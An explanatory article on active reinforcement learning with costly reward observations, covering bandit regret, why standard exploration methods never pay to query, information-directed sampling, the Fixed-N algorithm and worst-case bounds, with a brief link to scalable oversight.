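# Active reinforcement learning when observing the reward has a cost

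## What does it mean for an agent to pay to see its reward?

In active reinforcement learning (active RL), an agent sees the reward for an action only if it pays a cost. Rewards it doesn't see still count towards its score. At every step, the agent therefore chooses both an action and whether to pay to see the resulting reward. Paying is worthwhile only if it improves the agent's later actions enough to outweigh the cost. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, first presented at a workshop in 2016, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) consider the subject's central question to be how to quantify this long-term value.

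### States, rewards and bandits

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of methods for learning to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. At each step, the learner, or agent, observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how good that action was in that state. The environment then moves to a new state and the cycle repeats. For a warehouse robot, the state might be its position and battery charge, the action might be the direction it drives in, and the reward might be 1 for each parcel it delivers. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the sum of the rewards it collects is its return. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's goal as choosing the policy that maximizes the expected return. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, use a common variant in which a discount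 factor below 1 gives rewards less weight the later they arrive.

The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, and a transition function P that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In most RL problems, the agent doesn't know P or R at first and has to learn about them by acting.

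A multi-armed bandit is the special case with a single state. The name comes from slot machines. The agent faces k arms, each with its own unknown average payoff, and pulls one in each of T rounds. Since the agent learns only about the arm it pulls, it must trade off gathering information (exploration) against earning reward (exploitation). *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) presents the bandit as the simplest possible form of this trade-off. According to *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024), the first motivation for studying bandits was to design "ethical" medical trials, which would produce useful data while doing as little harm as possible to the patients.

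The usual measure of a bandit algorithm is its regret, the reward it loses compared with always pulling the best arm. If the best arm gives an average reward of 0.8 and another arm gives 0.2, the gap between them is 0.6, and pulling the worse arm ten times adds 6 to the agent's expected regret.

### When somebody has to produce the reward

In all of this, observing the reward is free. That assumption is reasonable for a video game that shows the score on the screen, or wherever an engineer has written down the whole reward function, but less so when people produce the rewards one at a time while the agent is running. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial of two treatments. Both treatments are cheap, but having doctors evaluate whether a treatment worked costs £5,000 for each additional patient. A bandit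 algorithm assigns the treatments, and after 200 trials the difference between their average evaluations is tiny, which raises the question of whether the trial should continue.

An ordinary bandit algorithm cannot answer this sensibly because its calculation leaves out the £5,000 cost of each evaluation. It uses only the estimated difference between the arms. When that difference is tiny, giving a patient the slightly worse treatment does little harm, so the algorithm counts almost no loss from further exploration. Suppose the better treatment is worth at most £10 more per patient and 1,000 patients are still waiting. Knowing for certain which treatment is better would then gain at most £10,000, the price of two evaluations, and two more are unlikely to settle what 200 have not. The hospital should therefore stop evaluating, pick the treatment that looks better and go on treating patients,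 whose recoveries matter just as much when no doctor records them.

The same structure appears wherever judging an action is slower or more expensive than taking it. The leading example in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, 2023) is a system that moderates short-lived messages. It has to decide before anyone can look at a message, but an accurate verdict on its decision still needs a human reviewer. The paper also mentions small battery-powered devices, which can use a lot of power just to sense the outcome of an action. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of drug discovery, where a model can propose billions of molecules but testing one takes weeks of laboratory work and thousands of dollars. Its other example is training language models on human feedback, where text is cheap to generate but reliable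 judgements of it are expensive.

This last case connects active RL to AI safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) discusses "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising a system when people can evaluate only a small fraction of its decisions, and suggests that an effective method for RL with partly missing rewards might be a strong first step towards solving it. In active RL, the agent itself decides which of its actions are evaluated.

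### The formal problem

Schulze and Evans define an active RL problem as a tuple (S, A, P, R, τ, c). The first five components make up an ordinary MDP that lasts for τ steps. The sixth, c > 0, is the query cost of observing one reward, measured in the same units as reward. At the start, the agent knows everything in the tuple except P and R.

At step t the agent chooses a pair (iₜ, aₜ). The second member, aₜ, is an ordinary action. The first is 1 if the agent queries, which means that it pays to see the reward of that action, and 0 if it does not. A query brings in rₜ − c and shows the agent the number rₜ, its label. Without a query the agent earns rₜ in full but sees only a blank, which Schulze and Evans write as ⊥, and it learns nothing about R from that step. It does see the next state either way, so knowledge of how the environment moves comes free. Over T steps the return is

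Return = Σₜ (rₜ − c·iₜ) = (sum of all rewards, seen and unseen) − c·n,

where n is the number of queries.

The first term includes every reward, whether or not the agent observes it, so a bad action still counts against an agent that chose not to look. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a task in which a human supervisor hands out the rewards and then leaves. The agent stops seeing rewards, but the task has not changed, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present.

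For example, an agent might face a two-armed bandit for five steps, with a query cost of 0.5. The left arm always gives a reward of 0.2 and the right arm always gives 1, but the agent does not know this. It pulls each arm once and queries the reward both times, then pulls the right arm for the remaining three steps without querying.

| Step | Arm | Query? | Reward earned | What the agent sees | Added to return |
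|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Yes | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| 2 | Right | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Right | No | 1 | ⊥ | 1 |
| 4 | Right | No | 1 | ⊥ | 1 |
| 5 | Right | No | 1 | ⊥ | 1 |
| Total | | 2 queries | 4.2 | | 3.2 |

Most of the return comes from rewards that the agent never saw. If it had made the same pulls and queried all five, it would have earned the same 4.2 but paid 2.5 for the queries, leaving 1.7. An agent that picks one arm at random and never queries gets either 1 or 5, which averages 3. So the two queries were barely worth making. At any query cost above 0.6, the random choice would have done better on average.

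Prior knowledge can reduce the number of queries an agent needs, because the agent doesn't have to observe rewards it can predict. If it knew that one arm gives a reward of 0.2 and the other gives 1, but not which was which, a single query on either arm would reveal both rewards, and the average return would rise to 4.1.

In the bandit version, the active bandit, regret has to include the money spent on looking:

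Regret = Σₜ (mean reward of the best arm − mean reward of the arm pulled at t) + c·n.

*Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) also splits regret into lost reward and a cost penalty. In the example, the agent loses 0.8 by pulling the left arm once and spends 1.0 on queries, so its regret is 1.8, the difference between the perfect score of 5 and its return of 3.2.

Tucker and colleagues point out that, at any single step, not querying always scores higher than querying, by exactly c. Ordinary exploration methods break down here because they choose whatever looks best under some guess about the world, and querying never looks best.

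### From free labels to unaffordable ones

When the query cost c is 0, the agent may as well query every time, and active RL reduces to ordinary RL. Krueger and colleagues observe that when c is well above the gaps between the arms' mean rewards, the problem becomes best-arm identification. Pulling a poor arm while learning then matters little compared with the cost of a query, and the quality of the arm the agent has settled on when it stops querying matters most. If c is higher still, the best plan may be to never query and to act only on prior beliefs.

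Whether a given price is high depends on how long the agent can use what it learns. With five steps, testing each arm once beats choosing at random only if the price is below 0.6 per query. With 1,000 steps on the same bandit, testing each arm once is better up to a price of almost 200. The problem is hard at intermediate prices, where some queries are worth their price and others are not. Schulze and Evans say the difficulty is that the agent must choose which of its actions to query, which standard RL algorithms have no way to do.

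### Two simplifying assumptions

Krueger and colleagues acknowledge two simplifications in their version of the problem. The agent sees a reward immediately after paying for it, and it can pay only for the reward of its current action. Both assumptions are harmless if a sensor supplies the reward labels, but each leaves something out if a person does.

Immediate answers require somebody who is always ready to give them, and keeping a person on call is expensive even when few questions arrive. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a query cost that varies with the situation, perhaps set by the person at the time, could reflect this. No query cost will help if the agent acts much faster than a human can respond. Such an agent may take a hundred more actions and send several redundant queries before the first label comes back, and the formal model doesn't represent this delay. Krueger and colleagues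 cite TAMER, an earlier framework from 2009 for training agents through human feedback, which explicitly accounts for delay and noise in the teacher's responses.

A better reason for restricting questions to the current action is that a person watching the agent may notice things that the agent's description of the state omits, and can use them to judge what just happened. A question about an earlier state, described in the agent's terms, would lose that information. But if the agent's description captures everything that matters, Krueger and colleagues accept that it could also ask about past or hypothetical actions. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, the agent waits until an episode is over, then asks for feedback only on the steps it is most uncertain about. Chaudhari and colleagues work entirely with stored data, in which any recorded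 state can be labelled.

An agent that can ask only about the present must visit a rare state to learn its reward, and must take a harmful action to find out that it is harmful. A reviewer with a log can wait to see which moments mattered, and one who answers hypothetical questions could rule out an action before the agent takes it. The basic definition also assumes that a label is always available, which is false when, say, the supervisor has gone home.

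### A price, a cap or an allowance

One way to limit an agent's queries is to subtract a cost from its score for each one. The agent can then query as often as it likes, but it has to judge when another label is no longer worth the cost. *The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) lets the cost vary by action, since a short factual answer from an AI system is cheap to check, while a long mathematical derivation or a legal argument may take an expert. The agent also may not know the cost in advance. *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* contrasts the known cost of paying for a label with the possibly unknown cost of irritating a user by repeatedly asking for an opinion.

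A label budget is a hard cap on the number of queries. Chaudhari and colleagues, for example, let their learner see the rewards of only a fixed number of states. Labels within the cap have no cost, and unused queries are worth nothing at the end, so the agent only has to decide which labels would be most useful, not whether each one justifies a cost.

Efroni, Merlis and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning*, study caps that can grow over time. Their budget B(t) is the total number of queries allowed up to round t. It never decreases, and the agent may query only while its running total is below B(t). The budget can be fixed from the start, or it can grow in proportion to time, so that the agent can query, for example, one round in ten on average. It can also arrive in regular instalments, as when a team of reviewers has time for fifty cases a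 week. When the budget grows, its timing matters as well as its size, because queries that become available only in the last few rounds come too late to help much.

Putting a price on each reward observation makes sense when an overseer can hire more reviewers at a known rate. If the staff is fixed, a cap on observations fits better. A problem can also have both, as in *The Cost of Information* (2026), which studies bandits where observations have a price but the learner also gets a limited number for free.

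### Neighbouring problems

Active RL takes its name from active learning, in which a learner chooses which data points to have labelled, often those it is least certain about, in order to make accurate predictions. An active RL agent aims to collect reward, so observing a reward is useful only if it would change the agent's behaviour. Active RL also differs from RL with sparse rewards, where the agent observes every reward and most of them are zero. In active RL, an unobserved reward can have any value.

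In other work, such as *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020), the agent sees its reward for free and pays to find out which state it has reached. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that an agent's need to query rewards gradually disappears as its estimates of them improve, but in an environment that moves at random, it may have to keep measuring the state indefinitely, even after it has learned how the environment works.

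## Why do the usual exploration methods never ask?

Standard exploration methods choose which actions to try, but they give an active RL agent no reason to accept the cost of observing the reward. Most of them never query the reward, and random exploration queries it whether or not the information is useful.

This is easy to check on a bandit that Schulze and Evans used to test their algorithms. It has a query cost of 0.5 and two arms, one giving a reward of 1 with probability 0.2 and the other giving a reward of 1 with probability 0.8. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the agent knows these two probabilities but not which arm has which, and thinks the two possibilities equally likely. It can pull either arm with or without a query, so it has four actions. The table gives the average reward for each action after subtracting any query cost.

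| Action | If the left arm is better | If the right arm is better | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, no query | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Left, query | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Right, no query | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Right, query | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

### Optimism and Thompson sampling

An optimistic algorithm estimates each arm's average reward as the highest value consistent with the data, then pulls the arm with the highest estimate. The best-known example is the upper confidence bound (UCB) method. In an ordinary bandit, if an arm's estimate is too high, the rewards from pulling it bring the estimate down, and the agent switches to another arm.

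In the example, either arm could be the good one, so the hopeful estimate for both is 0.8 without a query and 0.3 with one. The agent pulls, say, the left arm without a query. It doesn't observe the reward, so the estimate stays at 0.8 and the agent faces the same choice in the next round. After 1,000 rounds it has still learned nothing. Schulze and Evans explain that an optimistic agent treats its hopeful model as if it were known, and in a known model a query only lowers the agent's return. Forcing the agent to query on every pull doesn't solve the problem. It would soon find the better arm, but would then net 0.3 per round from it, less than the 0.5 it could get by choosing arms at random.

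Thompson sampling draws one model at random from the agent's posterior, its probability distribution over possible rewards and dynamics given what it has seen, and takes the action that is best in that model. Normally, the agent tries each arm with the probability it assigns to that arm being best, and every pull sharpens the posterior. In the example, the agent draws one of the first two columns of the table. The best action is an unqueried pull of the left arm in one column and of the right arm in the other. Unqueried pulls don't reveal the reward, so the posterior stays at 50/50 and the agent switches between the arms at random forever, losing 0.3 per round on average, or 300 over 1,000 rounds. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, warn that Thompson sampling can suffer regret that, as here, grows in proportion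 to T. Partial monitoring is the general theory of repeated decisions in which the feedback need not reveal the loss suffered.

### Temporal-difference learning

A temporal-difference (TD) learner stores a value for each action in each state and doesn't need a model. After every step, it moves the value of the action it took towards the reward it received plus the value of the state it reached. Schulze and Evans point out that the learner comes to avoid queries everywhere, because a query always lowers an action's value by c.

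The usual exploration methods never query because their state leaves out what the agent knows. Pulling the right arm leads to the same next state with or without a query, so the two values differ only by the fee. If the right arm is the good one, its value is 0.3 with a query and 0.8 without. A query improves the agent's later choices by adding to its knowledge, but the update never credits the query with that improvement. Tree search can fix this by planning over what the agent knows as well as where it is. Recording the blank from an unqueried pull as a reward of 0 causes the opposite fault. An unqueried pull of the good arm then seems to be worth 0 and a queried one 0.3, so the learner keeps querying on every pull.

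### Random exploration

The simplest exploration method, ε-greedy, takes the action that looks best in most rounds and a random action in a small fraction ε of them. Some of these random actions are queries. With ε = 0.1 and the four actions in the table, the agent makes a random query in 5% of rounds, so it has more than a one-in-three chance of getting no label in the first 20 rounds, when a label would be most useful. Over 10,000 rounds it gets about 500 labels at a total query cost of 250, although 20 labels would have left almost no doubt about which arm is better. In another 5% of rounds it pulls a random arm without querying. This is wasteful because, as Krueger and colleagues note, an agent should try an arm it thinks is inferior only if it is going to query the result. If the agent had to walk down a corridor and press a button before it could see any reward, random moves would seldom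 get it to the button.

Other blind rules set a more sensible number of queries but still don't account for the query cost. Krueger and colleagues tested a rule that queries with probability 1/t in round t. It makes about ten queries in 10,000 rounds, whether a query costs 2 or 50, and they attribute its sometimes poor results to this insensitivity to cost. Schulze and Evans tried querying each action in each state the first N times the agent takes it. This worked well, but partly because every reward in their tests was 0 or 1, which limits how noisy the rewards can be. If one action's rewards were far noisier than another's, no single N would suit both.

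Blind querying can still work, though. Lattimore and Szepesvári repair Thompson sampling by adding a small share of uniformly random actions. If that share is proportional to T^(−1/3), where T is the horizon, regret grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the average loss per round falls towards zero as T grows. However, the designer has to know T in advance to set the share, and the random choices are still spread evenly over all actions.

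### A query pays only across models

Because of the fee, a query is never the best action in either of the first two columns of the table, or in any column we could add. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling*, observe that UCB and Thompson sampling take only actions that have some chance of being optimal. This is sensible in an ordinary bandit, where it keeps the agent from wasting pulls on clearly bad arms, but in active RL it rules out every query.

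Yet a query can easily be worth its cost. Suppose the example lasts 20 rounds. An agent that never queries earns 10 on average. Another agent queries its first pull, then stays with that arm if it sees a 1 and switches if it sees a 0. This rule picks the better arm with probability 0.8, so each later pull earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. The first round nets zero on average, because the query cost of 0.5 cancels the expected reward, and the other 19 rounds earn 12.92. The query raises expected future reward by 19 × (0.68 − 0.5) = 3.42, which is its value of information and well above its cost.

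An agent that already knew which column it was in would gain none of that 3.42, because the gain exists only when two models recommend different arms and the agent doesn't know which model is right. Any method that first settles on one model, either by choosing the most optimistic one or by sampling one at random, has no reason left to query when it compares the actions. Krueger and colleagues add that no index strategy, which scores each arm separately and takes the highest score, can solve the problem, because the choice between two arms can depend on a third.

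Paying for information does not always look this bad. *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2019) describes a game called costly matching pennies, in which the learner guesses a hidden coin and loses 1 if it is wrong, but never finds out whether it was right. Instead of guessing, it can pay a fee to see the coin. With a fee of 1/4, looking is the best action whenever the coin is close to fair, since a blind guess then loses about 1/2 on average. Paying the fee in this game avoids the risk of a bad guess, whereas an active RL agent that pays to see its reward still runs the risk of a bad pull.

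### Information-directed sampling

The main principled repair gives information a place in the choice itself. Russo and Van Roy call it information-directed sampling (IDS). In each round it considers every probability distribution π over the available actions, and for each one computes

Ψ(π) = Δ(π)² / g(π).

Δ(π) is the expected regret in this round, including any query cost. The denominator, g(π), is the expected information gain, which is how much the next observation should reduce the agent's uncertainty about which action is best. Entropy measures that uncertainty, and is 1 bit when two arms are equally likely to be best and 0 when the agent is sure. IDS acts according to the distribution with the lowest information ratio, Ψ, which is roughly the squared regret per bit of information gained.

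In the example, an unqueried pull has an expected regret of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and an information gain of 0, so its ratio is infinite. A queried pull has an expected regret of 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The label moves the agent's belief from 50/50 to 80/20, which cuts the entropy from 1 bit to 0.72, a gain of 0.28. The ratio is therefore 0.8² / 0.28, or about 2.3.

Mixing the two does slightly better. If the agent queries with probability q, the ratio is (0.3 + 0.5q)² / 0.28q, which is lowest, at about 2.16, when q = 0.6. More generally, when only one kind of query is available, the best q is the smaller of 1 and the expected regret of the best unqueried pull divided by c. After one label, the favoured arm has an expected regret of only 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so q drops to 0.24. A second label that agrees with the first lowers q to 0.07.

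Russo and Van Roy show why the randomness matters with an example of two arms. One is known to give a reward half the time, and the other gives a reward either three quarters or one quarter of the time. If a fixed rule picks the known arm, it learns nothing, so its belief stays the same and it picks that arm forever. If the rule instead picks the unknown arm regardless of its belief, it keeps picking that arm even after learning that it is the worse one. Russo and Van Roy prove that IDS avoids this trap and never needs to randomize between more than two actions.

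IDS also counts only information about which action is best. Russo and Van Roy contrast it with a variant that counts any information about the unknown rewards. In their example, a shop can show a customer any number of products, so showing all of them is always best. The variant still leaves out the customer's favourite to learn the second favourite, then leaves that out too, and so loses sales to gain information it never uses.

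### What the ratio guarantees

Russo and Van Roy prove that a policy's expected regret over T rounds is at most √(Ψ̄ · H · T), where Ψ̄ is the policy's average information ratio and H is the entropy of its initial belief about the best action. In the example, H is 1 bit, and the ratio starts at 2.16 and falls as the agent learns. Expected regret over 1,000 rounds is therefore at most about 46, compared with 300 for never querying and at least 500 for querying every time. Their proof assumes that the agent's observations determine its reward, which is false when it pulls an arm without querying. Lattimore and Szepesvári restate the core bound for partial monitoring, where this assumption is unnecessary.

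*Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2020) turns the idea into an algorithm that doesn't need a prior. It applies to problems in which rewards depend linearly on unknown parameters and the agent may never see the rewards. It uses a cautious overestimate of each action's regret, and measures information by how much an observation would narrow down the parameters. Regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, if the agent can compare the actions that might be best by taking only those actions. It grows as T^(2/3) if the agent must sometimes take an action it knows to be bad, as on a production line where inspecting a product destroys it. With finitely many actions, no algorithm can improve on either rate by more than logarithmic factors.

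Their proof for the slower case uses the same kind of mixture as the example. The agent takes the action that looks best, but switches to the most informative one with probability equal to the estimated regret of the first. They also show that the estimated regret of IDS in any round is at most twice the smallest estimated regret available. In the example it is exactly twice as large, at 0.6 compared with 0.3.

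According to Krueger and colleagues, active bandits belong to the slower class, so the rate IDS achieves on them is no better than that of well-tuned random exploration. However, IDS needs no tuning, and it directs its queries to where they tell the agent most. *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring* (2022) proves upper and lower bounds on the best achievable regret in terms of a generalised version of the information ratio, which suggests that the ratio reflects the difficulty of the problem itself.

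### Where it falls short

The ratio ignores how many rounds remain. In the last round of the example, an agent with a 50/50 belief would still query with probability 0.6, although it could never use the answer. Russo and Van Roy found that this omission did little harm when rewards were free to observe. On a ten-armed bandit lasting 10 rounds, their method had a regret of 9.8, against 9.2 for a rival method that took the horizon into account. Over 2,000 rounds, its regret was lower, at 68.4 against 80.0. With a query cost, each pointless query near the end loses a further 0.5.

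An agent that uses the ratio also doesn't always adjust to the quality of the labels. If a careless reviewer's labels carried only a tenth as much information, the ratio of every mixture would rise tenfold, so the best mixture would stay the same and the agent would query just as often. Valuing queries by the future reward they bring avoids this problem, but valuing them one at a time makes the agent stop querying too early.

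Computing the ratio is also slow. In Russo and Van Roy's tests with 10 arms, IDS took about 0.011 seconds per decision and Thompson sampling took 0.000025. With 70 arms, IDS took 0.19 seconds, more than 6,000 times as long as Thompson sampling. Much of the increase comes from comparing actions in pairs. An active bandit has two actions for every arm, so it has about four times as many pairs. Kirschner and colleagues reduce the computation to the level of UCB by using a cruder regret estimate, but leave open how to run IDS efficiently on very large sets of actions. The information gain can be even harder to compute, because it may require averaging over a huge space of possible models. Russo and Van Roy approximate it from random samples.

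*Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) extends the near-optimal guarantees to more settings, including ones where the agent sees some context before acting, and leaves problems outside the linear framework to future work. All these results concern repeated single decisions, where an action does not affect the situation the agent faces next.

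## How many rewards are worth buying?

The right number of labels depends on the query cost, c, and the number of rounds, T. In an active bandit, the agent should buy all its labels at the start. Krueger and colleagues explain that an agent that declines to query in one round enters the next with the same information and fewer rounds in which to use a new label, so it has even less reason to query. The agent therefore has to choose n, the number of labels to buy before it stops for good.

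### Balancing labels against mistakes

The average of n noisy rewards typically misses the true mean by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many labels. Suppose that an agent with n labels loses at most B/√n per round, on average, by pulling the wrong arm. B is a constant that depends on the number of arms and how noisy their rewards are. Over T rounds, the agent's regret, including what it pays for labels, is then at most about

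cn + TB/√n.

Buying one more label costs c and reduces the loss from mistakes by about TB/(2n^(3/2)). The agent should keep buying until these two amounts are equal, which happens at

n = (TB/2c)^(2/3).

At that point the loss from mistakes is twice the cost of the labels, which is cn. The total is 3cn, or about 1.9 × c^(1/3) × (TB)^(2/3), so regret grows in proportion to c^(1/3) T^(2/3). The table gives some values for B = 1.

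| Rounds (T) | Query cost (c) | Labels (n) | Label bill | Loss from mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 292 | 292 | 585 | 877 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 73 | 585 | 1,170 | 1,754 |
| 80,000 | 1 | 1,170 | 1,170 | 2,339 | 3,509 |

If labels become eight times as expensive, the agent buys a quarter as many and its total cost doubles. If the task becomes eight times as long, the agent buys four times as many labels and its total cost quadruples, so its cost per round halves, from 0.088 to 0.044. If every round came with a free label, the total cost would be B√T by the same formula, which is only 100 for 10,000 rounds and becomes 2.8 times as large when the task is eight times as long.

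The agent doesn't need to get n exactly right. Buying twice as many labels as the formula gives raises the total by 14%, and buying half as many raises it by 11%. The formula isn't useful when c is very small or very large. With T = 10,000 and B = 1, it gives more than 10,000 labels if c is below 0.005, so the agent should query every time. If c is above about 185, the total exceeds 5,000, which is the most an agent choosing at random between two arms can expect to lose when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

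### The Fixed-N algorithm

Tucker and colleagues turn this calculation into an algorithm called Fixed-N. It runs an ordinary bandit algorithm whose expected regret over n labelled rounds is at most B√n, and queries the reward in each of the first (TB/2c)^(2/3) rounds. It then keeps running the same algorithm without querying.

Tucker and colleagues' proof that Fixed-N achieves regret of order c^(1/3) T^(2/3) relies on what they call the uniform regret assumption. It requires the base algorithm's total regret to grow no faster than √n while labels are coming in, and its average regret per round to be no higher after they stop than before. The average regret over all T rounds is then at most B/√n, which gives the term TB/√n in the formula. They report that UCB and Thompson sampling meet the assumption but most explore-then-commit algorithms do not. Explore-then-commit algorithms typically try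 every arm equally often for a set period and then settle on one, so their regret during that period grows in proportion to n.

UCB sometimes pulls an arm that looks worse, in order to check it. If the labels stop at that moment, its estimates no longer change, and it may pull that arm in all the unlabelled rounds that follow. The agent can prevent this by choosing arms at random in the proportions in which it pulled them before, which keeps its expected regret per round the same. Thompson sampling has a milder version of the problem, because it keeps switching between arms after the labels stop. An agent that is 80% sure which of two arms is better would then expect to pull the worse one 32% of the time, compared with 20% if it always pulled the one it thinks is better.

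There is also a case against using a low-regret algorithm while learning. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that the more tightly an algorithm limits its regret while exploring, the larger its worst-case error in the final choice of arm. Such an algorithm rarely pulls the arms that look poor, so it stays uncertain about them. Avoiding those arms saves little when labels are expensive. If a label costs 1 and the gap between two arms is 0.05, a labelled pull costs 1 on the better arm and 1.05 on the worse one, counting lost reward, so the agent may as well sample both equally. Explore-then-commit can therefore be a sensible choice here, even though it fails the uniform regret assumption.

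Fixed-N requires T in advance. When T is unknown, Tucker and colleagues start with a guess and double it whenever the run exceeds it, keeping the labels already bought. Each doubling raises the recommended number of labels by about 59%. In their tests on real data, this did not hurt the performance of any algorithm.

### How worst-case constants overbuy

The agent also needs a value for B. For UCB, Tucker and colleagues use

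B = 8√(k log(Tk/δ)),

where k is the number of arms and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With two arms, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, B is about 40.6. At a query cost of 1, Fixed-N then buys about 3,460 labels, nearly twelve times as many as with B = 1. The guaranteed total is about 10,400, which is more than the 10,000 an agent would lose if it never queried and always pulled the worst arm imaginable. The guarantee has the right rate of growth, but at this horizon it is empty.

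A more direct calculation gives a much smaller number of labels. Suppose the agent divides n labels equally between two arms, whose rewards are 1 about half the time and 0 otherwise, and then always chooses the arm with the higher average. The standard error of the estimated difference between the arms is 1/√n. The agent is unlikely to miss a large gap, and missing a small one loses little, so the expected loss per round after the labels are used is at most about 0.17/√n, whatever the gap. With B = 0.17, the formula recommends about 90 labels, and the worst-case total is about 270. The UCB constant gives 38 times as many labels because it has to work for every reward distribution between 0 and 1 and for all arms and rounds at once, and because the proof is loose.

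Tucker and colleagues tested Fixed-N with this constant on two-armed bandits with a query cost of 1, over 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 rounds. Its regret varied little between runs and did not depend on the gap between the arms, because the algorithm sets the number of labels to buy before observing any rewards. With δ = 0.05 and 10,000 rounds, the labels alone cost 0.35 per round, even if the arms are so different that a few dozen labels would have been enough to identify the better one. On data from Yahoo's front page, where the task was to pick an article for each visitor, Fixed-N did poorly because it bought more labels than it needed.

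### Why no rule does better in the worst case

An agent that looks at its labels before deciding whether to buy more can avoid much of this waste, but it still can't beat c^(1/3) T^(2/3) on the hardest bandits, those with a gap near (c/T)^(1/3). The table shows why for two arms, 10,000 rounds and a query cost of 1. Detecting a gap Δ is assumed to require roughly 1/Δ² labels, the number at which the standard error equals the gap.

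| Gap | Loss from always pulling the worse arm | Rough cost of detecting the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.0464 | 464 | 464 |
| 0.2 | 2,000 | 25 |

The agent should ignore a gap of 0.01 but observe enough rewards to detect a gap of 0.2. At a gap of 0.0464, the loss from a mistake equals the cost of observing the rewards needed to avoid it, so the agent does poorly either way.

Tucker and colleagues make this precise with a game of k coins, in which heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0. All the coins are fair except one, chosen at random, which comes up heads with probability (1 + ε)/2. The agent loses ε/2 in expected reward each time it flips a fair coin instead of the biased one.

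They compare this with an imaginary game in which all the coins are fair. The agent has T flips in total, so at least two thirds of the coins get no more than 3T/k flips on average. Each of those coins has at least an even chance of getting no more than 6T/k flips. The special coin was picked at random and is no different from the others in the imaginary game, so the agent flips it no more than 6T/k times with probability at least 1/3.

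Now the special coin gets its bias back. The agent can respond to the bias only through the flips it pays to see, and Tucker and colleagues prove that seeing n flips changes the probability of any event by at most ε√n. The agent therefore still neglects the special coin with probability at least 1/3 − ε√n, and when it does, it loses ε/2 in at least T − 6T/k rounds. Its expected regret is at least

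(ε/2) × (T − 6T/k) × (1/3 − ε√n) + cn.

The agent will probably miss the special coin if it buys few labels, but buying many costs too much. If ε is (c/T)^(1/3), regret is proportional to c^(1/3) T^(2/3) even with the best number of labels n. Choosing more cleverly which flips to observe doesn't help, because the limit of ε√n applies to any choice.

The proof shows how fast regret must grow, but its lower bound is small, only about 26 for ten coins, 10,000 rounds and a query cost of 1. With six coins or fewer, the proof gives no lower bound, although Krueger and colleagues reach the same T^(2/3) rate from general results on partial monitoring.

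The lower bound also doesn't show how regret depends on the number of arms. In Fixed-N, B grows roughly as √k, so regret grows roughly as k^(1/3), and having eight times as many arms about doubles the regret. *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (2014) proves that this dependence is right, up to logarithmic factors, in a related problem where rewards can change arbitrarily and the agent can pay to see the reward of any arm.

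### When the gap is fixed

The hardest gap, (c/T)^(1/3), shrinks as T grows. If the gap instead stays at some fixed Δ, longer tasks need only a few more labels. An agent that divides n labels equally between two arms settles on the worse one with probability at most e^(−nΔ²/2), so its expected loss from a wrong choice is at most TΔe^(−nΔ²/2). Adding the label bill, cn, and minimising the sum gives

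n = (2/Δ²) × log(TΔ³/2c).

For a gap of 0.2 and a query cost of 1, this comes to 184 labels over 10,000 rounds and 288 over 80,000. The sum rises 44%, from 234 to 338, whereas under the worst-case law it would quadruple. If Δ³ is less than 2c/T, the logarithm is negative and the agent shouldn't buy any labels, which agrees with the table of gaps above.

For a fixed gap Δ, then, the total cost of labels grows as c log T/Δ². In an ordinary bandit, the agent also needs about log T/Δ² pulls of the worse arm, but each pull adds only Δ to the regret, so regret grows as log T/Δ. Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini (2025), in *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations*, point out that this factor of Δ no longer cancels when labels have a price, because each label costs c however small the gap is. They show that any algorithm that does well on every fixed bandit must query each inferior arm about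 log T/Δ² times.

*Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* adds that the agent has to query the best arm about that often too. The agent can't tell that one arm is better than another by measuring only the worse one. An ordinary bandit algorithm can ignore this requirement because pulling the best arm adds no regret, but in an active bandit, querying the best arm costs as much as querying any other.

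The same paper proves that when two arms are exactly tied for best, an algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than every power of T on every bandit cannot keep its number of labels logarithmic in T. However many labels it has bought, one of the arms might still be slightly better, and even a tiny gap would matter over a long enough run. If T is finite and known, the agent can ignore any gap too small to be worth the labels needed to detect it.

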